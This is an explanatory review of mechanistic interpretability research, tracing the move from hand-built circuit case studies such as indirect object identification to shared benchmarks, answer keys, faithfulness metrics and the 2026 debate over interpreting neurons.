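# From case studies to shared benchmarks in interpretability research

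## What interpretability research is and what a benchmark adds

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training process sets by repeated correction on data. Developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that seeks explanations in terms of a network's internal parts and their causal roles. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a mechanism as being able to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to use the knowledge for a practical purpose such as controlling the network.

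By that definition, an explanation is testable. For years most researchers devised their own tests for the explanation or method they were proposing, but more recently they have begun to share tests.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" will probably continue with "Rome". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these lists in turn. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a block of simple units called neurons, which works on each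 position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Some techniques only read the activations. Lincroft and colleagues apply the final conversion at every layer to see which words the unfinished activation is closest to. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" was closest to "France", with "Paris" third. Another technique is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, a researcher might collect activations from thousands of sentences about landmarks and train a probe to name the country. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe finds only correlations.

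Researchers intervene on a model's computation to find what causes its outputs. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, save an activation, and insert it while the model runs on another prompt. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation from "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model answered "Paris" instead of "Rome". So that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

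The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare options for the Colosseum sentence. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that detect the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Ablation is less specific because overwriting an activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, may disrupt anything that depended on it, including the model's ability to recognize that the sentence is in English. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates patching and the search for circuits as the strongest support for causal claims but also as the most resource-intensive, with results that can depend on how the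 experimenter sets up the intervention.

Researchers hope to find features and circuits. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to stand for a concept, such as "located in France". Single neurons make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, which is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

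Heimersheim and Nanda invent a tiny circuit to show how this works. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", one neuron in the next layer recognises the combination and raises the score of "Prize", and nothing else matters. Now patch it in both directions, with random words as the other prompt:

- Put activations from the random words into the "Nobel Peace" run. Overwriting the head's output, the neuron's output or the representation of either word destroys the answer, so all of them are necessary.
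- Put activations from "Nobel Peace" into the random-word run. Of the parts inside the circuit, only the neuron's output brings "Prize" back by itself. The head's output is not sufficient, because the neuron also needs "Peace".

A researcher who ran only the second experiment could report a circuit of one neuron and miss the head. In real models, ablation can also make an important head look less important than it is, because a previously inactive backup head may take over part of its function. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

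### Benchmarks and the terms that go with them

Suppose two researchers propose different methods for finding circuits and test them on different prompts, in different models, and with different measures of success. Nobody can tell from their papers which method is better. A benchmark fixes the data, models and scoring rule so that researchers can compare the methods directly.

A competition that ran in 2026 has all the usual parts of a benchmark. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a task based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it correctly, and must decide whether the model would still be right if someone altered the problem in specified ways, such as changing its numbers. They may use the model's weights, activations or output probabilities. The plan called for 180 problems and at least eight models.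 The score is the share of correct verdicts.

A baseline is a simple or established method that a new one must beat. Without it, researchers could credit an elaborate method for something a simpler one already does. Here guessing scores 50%. In the organisers' trial on one model, a probe scored 58% and a classifier based on the model's signals of confidence scored 69%. The uncertainty in the probe's score was 7.5 percentage points, about as large as its lead over guessing.

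A private test set is data that the organisers keep to themselves so that nobody can tune a method to the answers. In this case it holds 30 unpublished problems. Entrants upload a program, and the organisers run it on their own machines without an internet connection. A leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by benchmark score, shows newcomers the best current method and gives everyone else a score to beat. Each new score also reveals a little about the hidden problems, which is a good reason to limit submissions, as these organisers do.

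A shared task is a time-limited open competition in which teams submit methods to one evaluation. It gets scattered researchers working on the same problem at the same time, and it produces a set of results that no single group chose. Turnout can be modest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams took part in that year's task, which covered circuits and related methods. The olympiad competition is also a shared task. Its closing workshop is scheduled for 11 December 2026, according to the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page of the Fields Model Initiative, which lends entrants computing power.

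Anyone who builds a benchmark has to choose the tasks, the models and the measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, describes a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". If that claim is wrong, a well-run benchmark that researchers follow will do more harm than one they ignore.

### Why explanations are harder to score than predictions

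A model's prediction that a landmark is in "Rome" can be scored with an atlas. But to score the claim that "this attention head carries the landmark's location to the end of the sentence", we need to know the model's true mechanism, which normally nobody does because no programmer wrote it down.

The gap is wide even for very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it. GPT-2 Small, an old language model used in many interpretability studies, has 117 million. Most interpretability researchers aim for something less strict than full understanding in Hilton's sense. Partial explanations can still be useful, but they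 don't provide a complete answer against which to check other explanations.

Published expert explanations can substitute for a missing answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations of an AI agent that designs its own experiments with those in human analyses of six circuit tasks. The agent initially looked competitive, and they then examined where it disagreed with the experts. An earlier study had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label came from a study of one narrow task, so it may hold only for that task. If an answer key is right only within unstated limits, good answers will be marked wrong. The agent's agreement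 with the experts was also suspect, because its language model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings.

Another option is for researchers to construct a model around a known mechanism, which gives them ground truth, and then check whether a method recovers that mechanism. Mueller and colleagues point out that this knowledge is required to measure recall, the share of the true circuit that a method finds, and precision, the share of what it finds that belongs to the true circuit. However, a method that works on a constructed model may not work on one whose mechanisms developed in training.

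For ordinary models, researchers usually measure faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation reproduces what the model does. They keep the proposed circuit, replace all other activations with ones from a changed prompt (a counterfactual input), and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This test does not require a known correct explanation, but it cannot show that the circuit is the only one that would pass or that people can understand it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation may reflect the computation accurately and still mean little to a human reader if its units do not match meaningful concepts.

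The olympiad competition uses a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Its organisers alter the problems, check whether each model still succeeds, and use the result as the correct answer, without testing for the mechanism behind it. The scoring is clear-cut, but a method can do well without explaining how any model reasons. The classifier that reached 69%, for example, used only signals of confidence.

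### From the first circuit papers to late 2026

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find. For several years the best-known results were accounts of such algorithms, worked out by hand, first for image models and then for language models. By 2024 researchers had released tests built on models with planted circuits. MIB followed in April 2025 with two public leaderboards, and a shared task based on it reported its findings that November. In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems and measuring its progress. Case studies continued, and in July 2026 Štefánik and colleagues still described much of the field as dominated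 by localised analyses that are hard to compare. By then AI agents could carry out parts of a circuit analysis. On 3 December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar turn at the AI company Anthropic, away from the complete decomposition of models and towards safety work expected to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Two claims and what would test them

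The question of whether this change was good for the field is too vague to answer as it stands, but it contains two claims that evidence can address separately.

One claim is that standard tests sped up progress. Better prediction and control of models, the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set, is a fairer measure of progress than higher scores, which would make the claim true by definition. Evidence for the claim would be that methods improved faster once a benchmark existed and the improvement carried over to models and tasks outside it, or that a benchmark showed a popular method to be no better than a simple baseline and researchers changed course as a result. Evidence against it would be that scores stalled, that they rose while investigators became no better at finding out what is wrong with an unfamiliar model, or that parts of the field without a benchmark progressed equally fast.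 A plain before-and-after comparison is weak evidence either way, because shared software, better open models and AI assistants arrived over the same years.

The other claim is that standard tests narrowed method diversity, meaning how many distinct approaches, tasks and models a field works on, and how evenly work is spread across them. The claim would gain support if papers concentrated on a benchmark's own tasks and models after its release, and if approaches that its scoring rule cannot handle became less common. It would lose support if diversity held steady or grew, or if the concentration came before the benchmark. There are signs that some of the concentration did come first. A task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" was already among the most studied in the field when Mueller and colleagues adopted it. They chose two of their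 four main tasks because researchers had not studied them, and warned that repeated work on the same tasks can produce gains that don't carry over to others.

Benchmarks are partly meant to weed out methods that fail, so a shorter list of methods is not always a loss. It is more worrying when researchers abandon an approach because it does not fit the test, though nobody has shown that it works less well. A benchmark could also speed up a field's progress while reducing the number of approaches researchers pursue.

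There are several kinds of evidence. Case studies show what researchers achieved without common tests, and models with built-in mechanisms show whether their methods find a known answer. Comparisons on shared benchmarks show which methods beat the baselines and how stable the rankings are. Blind exercises, in which one group hides a flaw in a model and others try to find it, are closer to practical use. Records of collaboration between laboratories help separate the effect of benchmarks from that of shared tools and computing power. The longest record on diversity comes from language-processing benchmarks outside the field, such as GLUE, a 2018 suite of language-understanding tests that has been cited for years. Researchers' judgements can cover things that counts and scores miss, but many of these researchers built the benchmarks or the methods being tested.

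## Case studies: explaining one behaviour in one model

In a case study, researchers pick one behaviour of one network and work out how the network's parts produce it. They decide for themselves how to test the explanation and when to stop.

### Features and circuits in an image model

*Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in 2020, is mostly about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. They spent thousands of hours studying neurons and the weights between them, which are parameters that set how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. They proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights link the features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative. For the last one, they had only anecdotal evidence from finding a few simple detectors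 in several image models.

Their best-tested feature was the curve detector, a neuron in an early layer that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments for the label. For example, when they generated images to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its activity faded and the detector for the next angle began to fire. The weights also fit the label. Each detector takes input from simpler curve detectors, with positive weights arranged along the curve, so it fires when there is a short tangent at each point. When they set weights by hand in this pattern, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

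Other neurons were harder to label. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues wrote that these had no subtle feature in common. They called such neurons polysemantic. They also found a clean car detector that fed into a group of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that the network was saving space by spreading the car feature over neurons that also detected other things, and named this superposition. Superposition became a standard reason for not interpreting neurons one at a time, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo it.

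### Induction heads and modular addition

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) turned to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They studied toy versions with attention heads but no neurons. They split each head's calculation into a part that determines where it attends and a part that determines what it copies from there. In models with at least two attention layers, they found induction heads, which continue repeated text.

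Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a passage and "Ada" appears again later. A previous-token head in the first layer has already recorded, at the position of "Lovelace", that "Ada" came before it. An induction head in the second layer matches the new "Ada" to that record, attends to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next word. This takes at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to larger models and reported that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text.

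In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the complete algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2, but in this task they wrapped around at 113. The network was trained on less than a third of the possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, then much later began rather suddenly to get the rest right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

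The trained network turns each number into an angle. For inputs *a* and *b* it combines sines and cosines using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. The frequency *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and the network adds up the scores from a handful of frequencies so that the right answer stands out. When Nanda, Chan and colleagues removed those frequencies from the activations, performance fell, and removing others did no harm. They could then measure how much of the algorithm was present at each point in training. It had been growing steadily before the sudden improvement.

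That measurement required knowing the algorithm first. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that modest changes to the architecture can lead networks to learn a different algorithm for addition.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained a behaviour that a real language model, GPT-2 Small, had learned from ordinary text. The model supplies "Mary", the indirect object, as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers chose this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

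The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. For comparison, the researchers filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but left no correct answer.

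Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on a head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces only what a head sends directly to chosen parts of the model, bypassing other heads. They worked backwards from the output:

1. They patched each head's direct path from the last position to the logits. Three heads in the later layers had a large positive effect. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Two others, the "negative name movers", lower the score of the name they attend to. The team guessed that these help the model hedge its bets.
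2. They looked for heads that influence what the name movers attend to, and found four. These attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first one. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, S being the subject of the sentence. They pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more.
3. They traced that information to four heads acting at the second "John". Two attend straight back to the first "John" and signal a duplicate. The other two are induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads. Here their output signals a position, whereas earlier work had found induction heads copying the next word.
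4. They removed all the name movers at once to check for missing parts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the job. They added the eight most influential of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues then subjected it to three tests.

The first criterion was faithfulness. The researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. They left the blocks of neurons untouched, so the 87% depends on those blocks as well as the circuit's 26 heads. Removing all the neuron blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

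Faithfulness tests can miss redundant parts, because if two separate circuits can each do the job, finding one is enough for a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets to remove, so they tried a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small differences. But the circuit failed the hardest test, in which they searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time and found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

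The third test, minimality, checks whether every part is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a situation in which removing it mattered. Removing any one of the heads in its situation changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so none was irrelevant, but some contributed very little.

They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, making it more faithful than the full circuit, but it did worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. A leaderboard based only on faithfulness would have ranked the less complete explanation higher.

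Finally, they used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on spotting duplicates, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John produced errors in only 0.4% of cases. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, but weaker evidence for the circuit as a whole, since, as they acknowledged, somebody could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

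Most of this procedure was specific to one task. The comparison sentences suit a choice between two names, and the researchers had to compute averages separately for each template because the grammar at a given position differs between templates. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate and induction heads for lack of time. The meaning of "circuit" had changed too, from connected features in *Zoom In* to connected attention heads.

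### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies that located behaviour inside language models. No two used the same ablation method. Four of them show the range:

| Behaviour | What the researchers replaced | What they put in | Token positions in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | Heads outside the circuit | Averages | Specific |
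| Completing Python documentation | Heads inside the circuit, on an altered prompt | Activations from the original prompt | All |
| Choosing a later year | Paths outside the circuit | Activations from an altered prompt | All |
| Recalling an athlete's sport | Paths outside the circuit | Activations from an altered prompt | Specific |

Miller and colleagues then varied the method for testing the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the reduced model scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. This test matches the original hypothesis best, so the overshoot is a bad sign for the circuit. Scores fell when the team used activations from individual sentences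 instead of averages, or replaced activations at every token position, and rose when the averages included more sentences.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but differed greatly from it on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

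Some of this sensitivity arises because researchers are asking different questions. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the computation that determines that the output is a name. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves that computation intact, which suits a researcher who does not need to explain it.

The same ambiguity can affect the answer key used to score methods for finding circuits. In a tiny model that researchers had compiled from a known program, one connection carried only the positions of tokens. The connection looks necessary if its values are replaced with zeros, which destroy that information, but dispensable if they are replaced with activations from another prompt, which preserve it. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to search for the circuit, and in an earlier test, methods were marked wrong for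 omitting connections that are necessary only under the zero test. When the answer key matched the type of replacement used, all three methods scored perfectly.

### The case for and against hand-picked examples

In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called the status quo "largely unproductive". They wanted more benchmarking and more work on finding and fixing faults. One of them, Stephen Casper, argued in a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, that mechanistic interpretability relied too much on toy problems and had produced little that engineers could use.

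The IOI study is open to some of these criticisms. Wang and colleagues picked a task with a simple solution in a model far smaller than the leading ones. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name. The explanation may therefore not hold even in a modestly larger model.

*Zoom In* had anticipated the demand for an "interpretability benchmark" and proposed natural science as an alternative model for the field. On this view, a circuit is a falsifiable claim about a particular network, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing the weights. Olah and colleagues pointed out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit to a model organism, a species that biologists study closely in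 the hope of learning about others.

The best support for this reply is that the IOI team was not looking for backup heads, negative heads or induction heads that signal positions, but found all three. A test written in advance could hardly have given credit for these findings. Backup behaviour has turned out to be a problem for ablation experiments generally. But a surprising finding still needs to be checked elsewhere, and case studies rarely include that step.

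The IOI study also drew later researchers to the same task, which partly explains the concentration of research on it before the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the task because success is easy to score and earlier findings are available for comparison. When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the circuit, it recited the main parts but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

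### Circuit tracing in a commercial model

In March 2025 Anthropic applied the case-study approach to one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's blocks of neurons using a large dictionary of features. They could then draw a graph, for a single prompt, of how the features influenced each other and the output. They checked parts of the graph by changing features in the original model.

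Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer, Austin. Swapping in features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the second line, and suppressing the planned word made it end the line differently. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit.

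The models were larger and the behaviours more varied than those critics of the earlier studies had seen. The published examples were still successes, and the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Reporting that rate makes hand-picking less of a problem, although the team itself judged what was satisfying. The graphs also did not explain why attention heads attend where they do. Researchers from several organisations later took up the method together.

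### The argument over neurons in late 2026

Circuit tracing used learned features because researchers thought single neurons were too tangled to interpret. Cammarata, one of the people behind that view, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that *Zoom In*, which he had co-written, misread its main example of superposition. In that example, a circuit he had found with Olah seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He now says that no later neuron reads out the supposedly hidden car feature. He also now thinks that the neuron that responded to cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

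Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret, but after he changed the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, he judged that 99–100% of them were. If he is right about the original circuit, misreading a single example helped steer researchers towards sparse autoencoders for years, which is what critics of hand-picked examples would fear. However, the correction came from studying the same kind of network in more detail.

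Cammarata's claim about language models is less secure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had reported that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure. Comparing the two figures is a poor way to measure progress, because the models, tools and definitions differ. Cammarata also warns against relying on a single "cleanliness" score, because it depends on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He counts this as a single job that grew, but another judge could reasonably count two.

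Other researchers were divided. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

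In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many neuron blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this comparison is easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's activity and substituted a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

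The sparsity result came from one model, but inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore look cleaner by percentage but leave a researcher many more neurons to explain.

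The case for neurons also rests on work from outside Goodfire. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that using neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as using sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits with neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas most earlier work studied what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the John credited with the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

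In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether readable neurons are also useful, comparing them with established methods. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

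## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

By 2023 researchers had worked out several circuits in small language models by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that these studies followed much the same routine. Researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided which parts of the network to treat as units, and patched repeatedly until they had removed everything unnecessary for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching and checked the results against the circuits found by hand.

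### Automating the search for a circuit

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and each edge is a path by which one node's output reaches a later node. The user supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, altered prompts that don't, and a threshold. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the complete graph and go to the output node.
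2. Pick an edge leading into that node and cut it temporarily, by replacing what it carries with its value on the altered prompt. Edges cut earlier stay cut.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from those of the intact model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than the threshold, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
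5. Repeat for every other edge into the node, then move back to the next node, until no nodes are left.

The surviving edges form the proposed circuit, and a higher threshold generally produces a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier cuts in place, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the result, as it did in one of the team's experiments.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the IOI task, an eight-minute run returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. The run missed the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. ACDC found those only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that the IOI study had not mentioned.

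### Hand-made circuits as an answer key

To compare ACDC with other methods, Conmy and colleagues treated each published circuit as correct and measured how well a method separated the edges inside it from those outside. Take an invented network with ten edges, four of which belong to the circuit. A method ranks all ten by importance and puts the true ones in 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th place. Its precision and recall depend on how many edges we keep:

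| Edges kept | True edges among them | Precision | Recall | Share of the six false edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% | 50% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all the cut-offs. It is the area under a plot of recall against the share of false edges kept, and it equals the chance that a random true edge ranks above a random false one. The true edge ranks higher in 20 of the 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

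A method can have a high AUROC and still make many errors when true edges are rare. The IOI key has 1,041 edges out of about 33,000. A method that kept all 1,041 and only 5% of the rest would have an AUROC of at least 0.95, but about 1,600 of its edges would be wrong and its precision would be about 40%.

ACDC scored 0.98 on completing Python documentation, 0.85 on the dates task and 0.87 on IOI. It beat two older methods that the team adapted, including subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. But when the methods used each task's own measure instead of KL divergence, ACDC fell to 0.46 on dates and 0.59 on IOI, below both older methods.

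These scores also depend on the key being correct. Suppose the third-ranked edge in the invented example is part of the mechanism, but the people who wrote the key overlooked it. Correcting the key would raise the method's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 and the precision of its top five edges from 60% to 80%. The error would not lower the scores of a worse method that missed the same edge.

Conmy and colleagues warned that their answer keys probably contained such mistakes. In the documentation task, the published set of eight heads included two that were irrelevant to the prompts. It also lacked a head that ACDC found and that the original researchers had later added to improve performance. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI circuit by overwriting parts of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 10,000 samples. Some parts outside the circuit affected the answer more than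 some parts inside it.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

One way to know a model's mechanism reliably is to write the mechanism before building the model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. An operation that handles each position separately becomes a block of neurons, and one that averages values from selected positions becomes an attention head.

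Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, from the tokens to the marks to the fractions.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The marks can only be 0 or 1.
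3. Translate each operation separately. The marking becomes a block of neurons and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that the marks are ready before the head averages them.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the activations, so that none interferes with another.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model uses 14 numbers to represent each token, 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. Anyone can compare an explanation of the model with the program line by line. But Miller and colleagues found that the answer key still has to match the type of ablation.

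The bigger problem is that compiled models are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues pointed out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition. A method that looked for non-zero weights could do well on compiled models but be useless on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, which produces superposition, but the parts that were entirely zero remain.

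### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

InterpBench, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues built, is a compromise. It has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. The researchers decided in advance which part of each new network should play which role, then trained it on three objectives:

- **Matching the circuit.** They ran the compiled model and the new one on the same input, and in both replaced the activation of the corresponding part with its value on another input. They trained the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
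- **Keeping other parts out.** They did the same to a part with no assigned role and penalised any change in the output.
- **Getting the answer right.** They also trained the model on the task without interference.

Earlier researchers had used this kind of training without the second objective. When Gupta and colleagues left it out, the assigned parts behaved correctly, but other parts also affected the output. They included it when training the main 16 models, and continued until both kinds of replacement gave the required output every time on validation data. The weights in these models were distributed much like those in an ordinary network.

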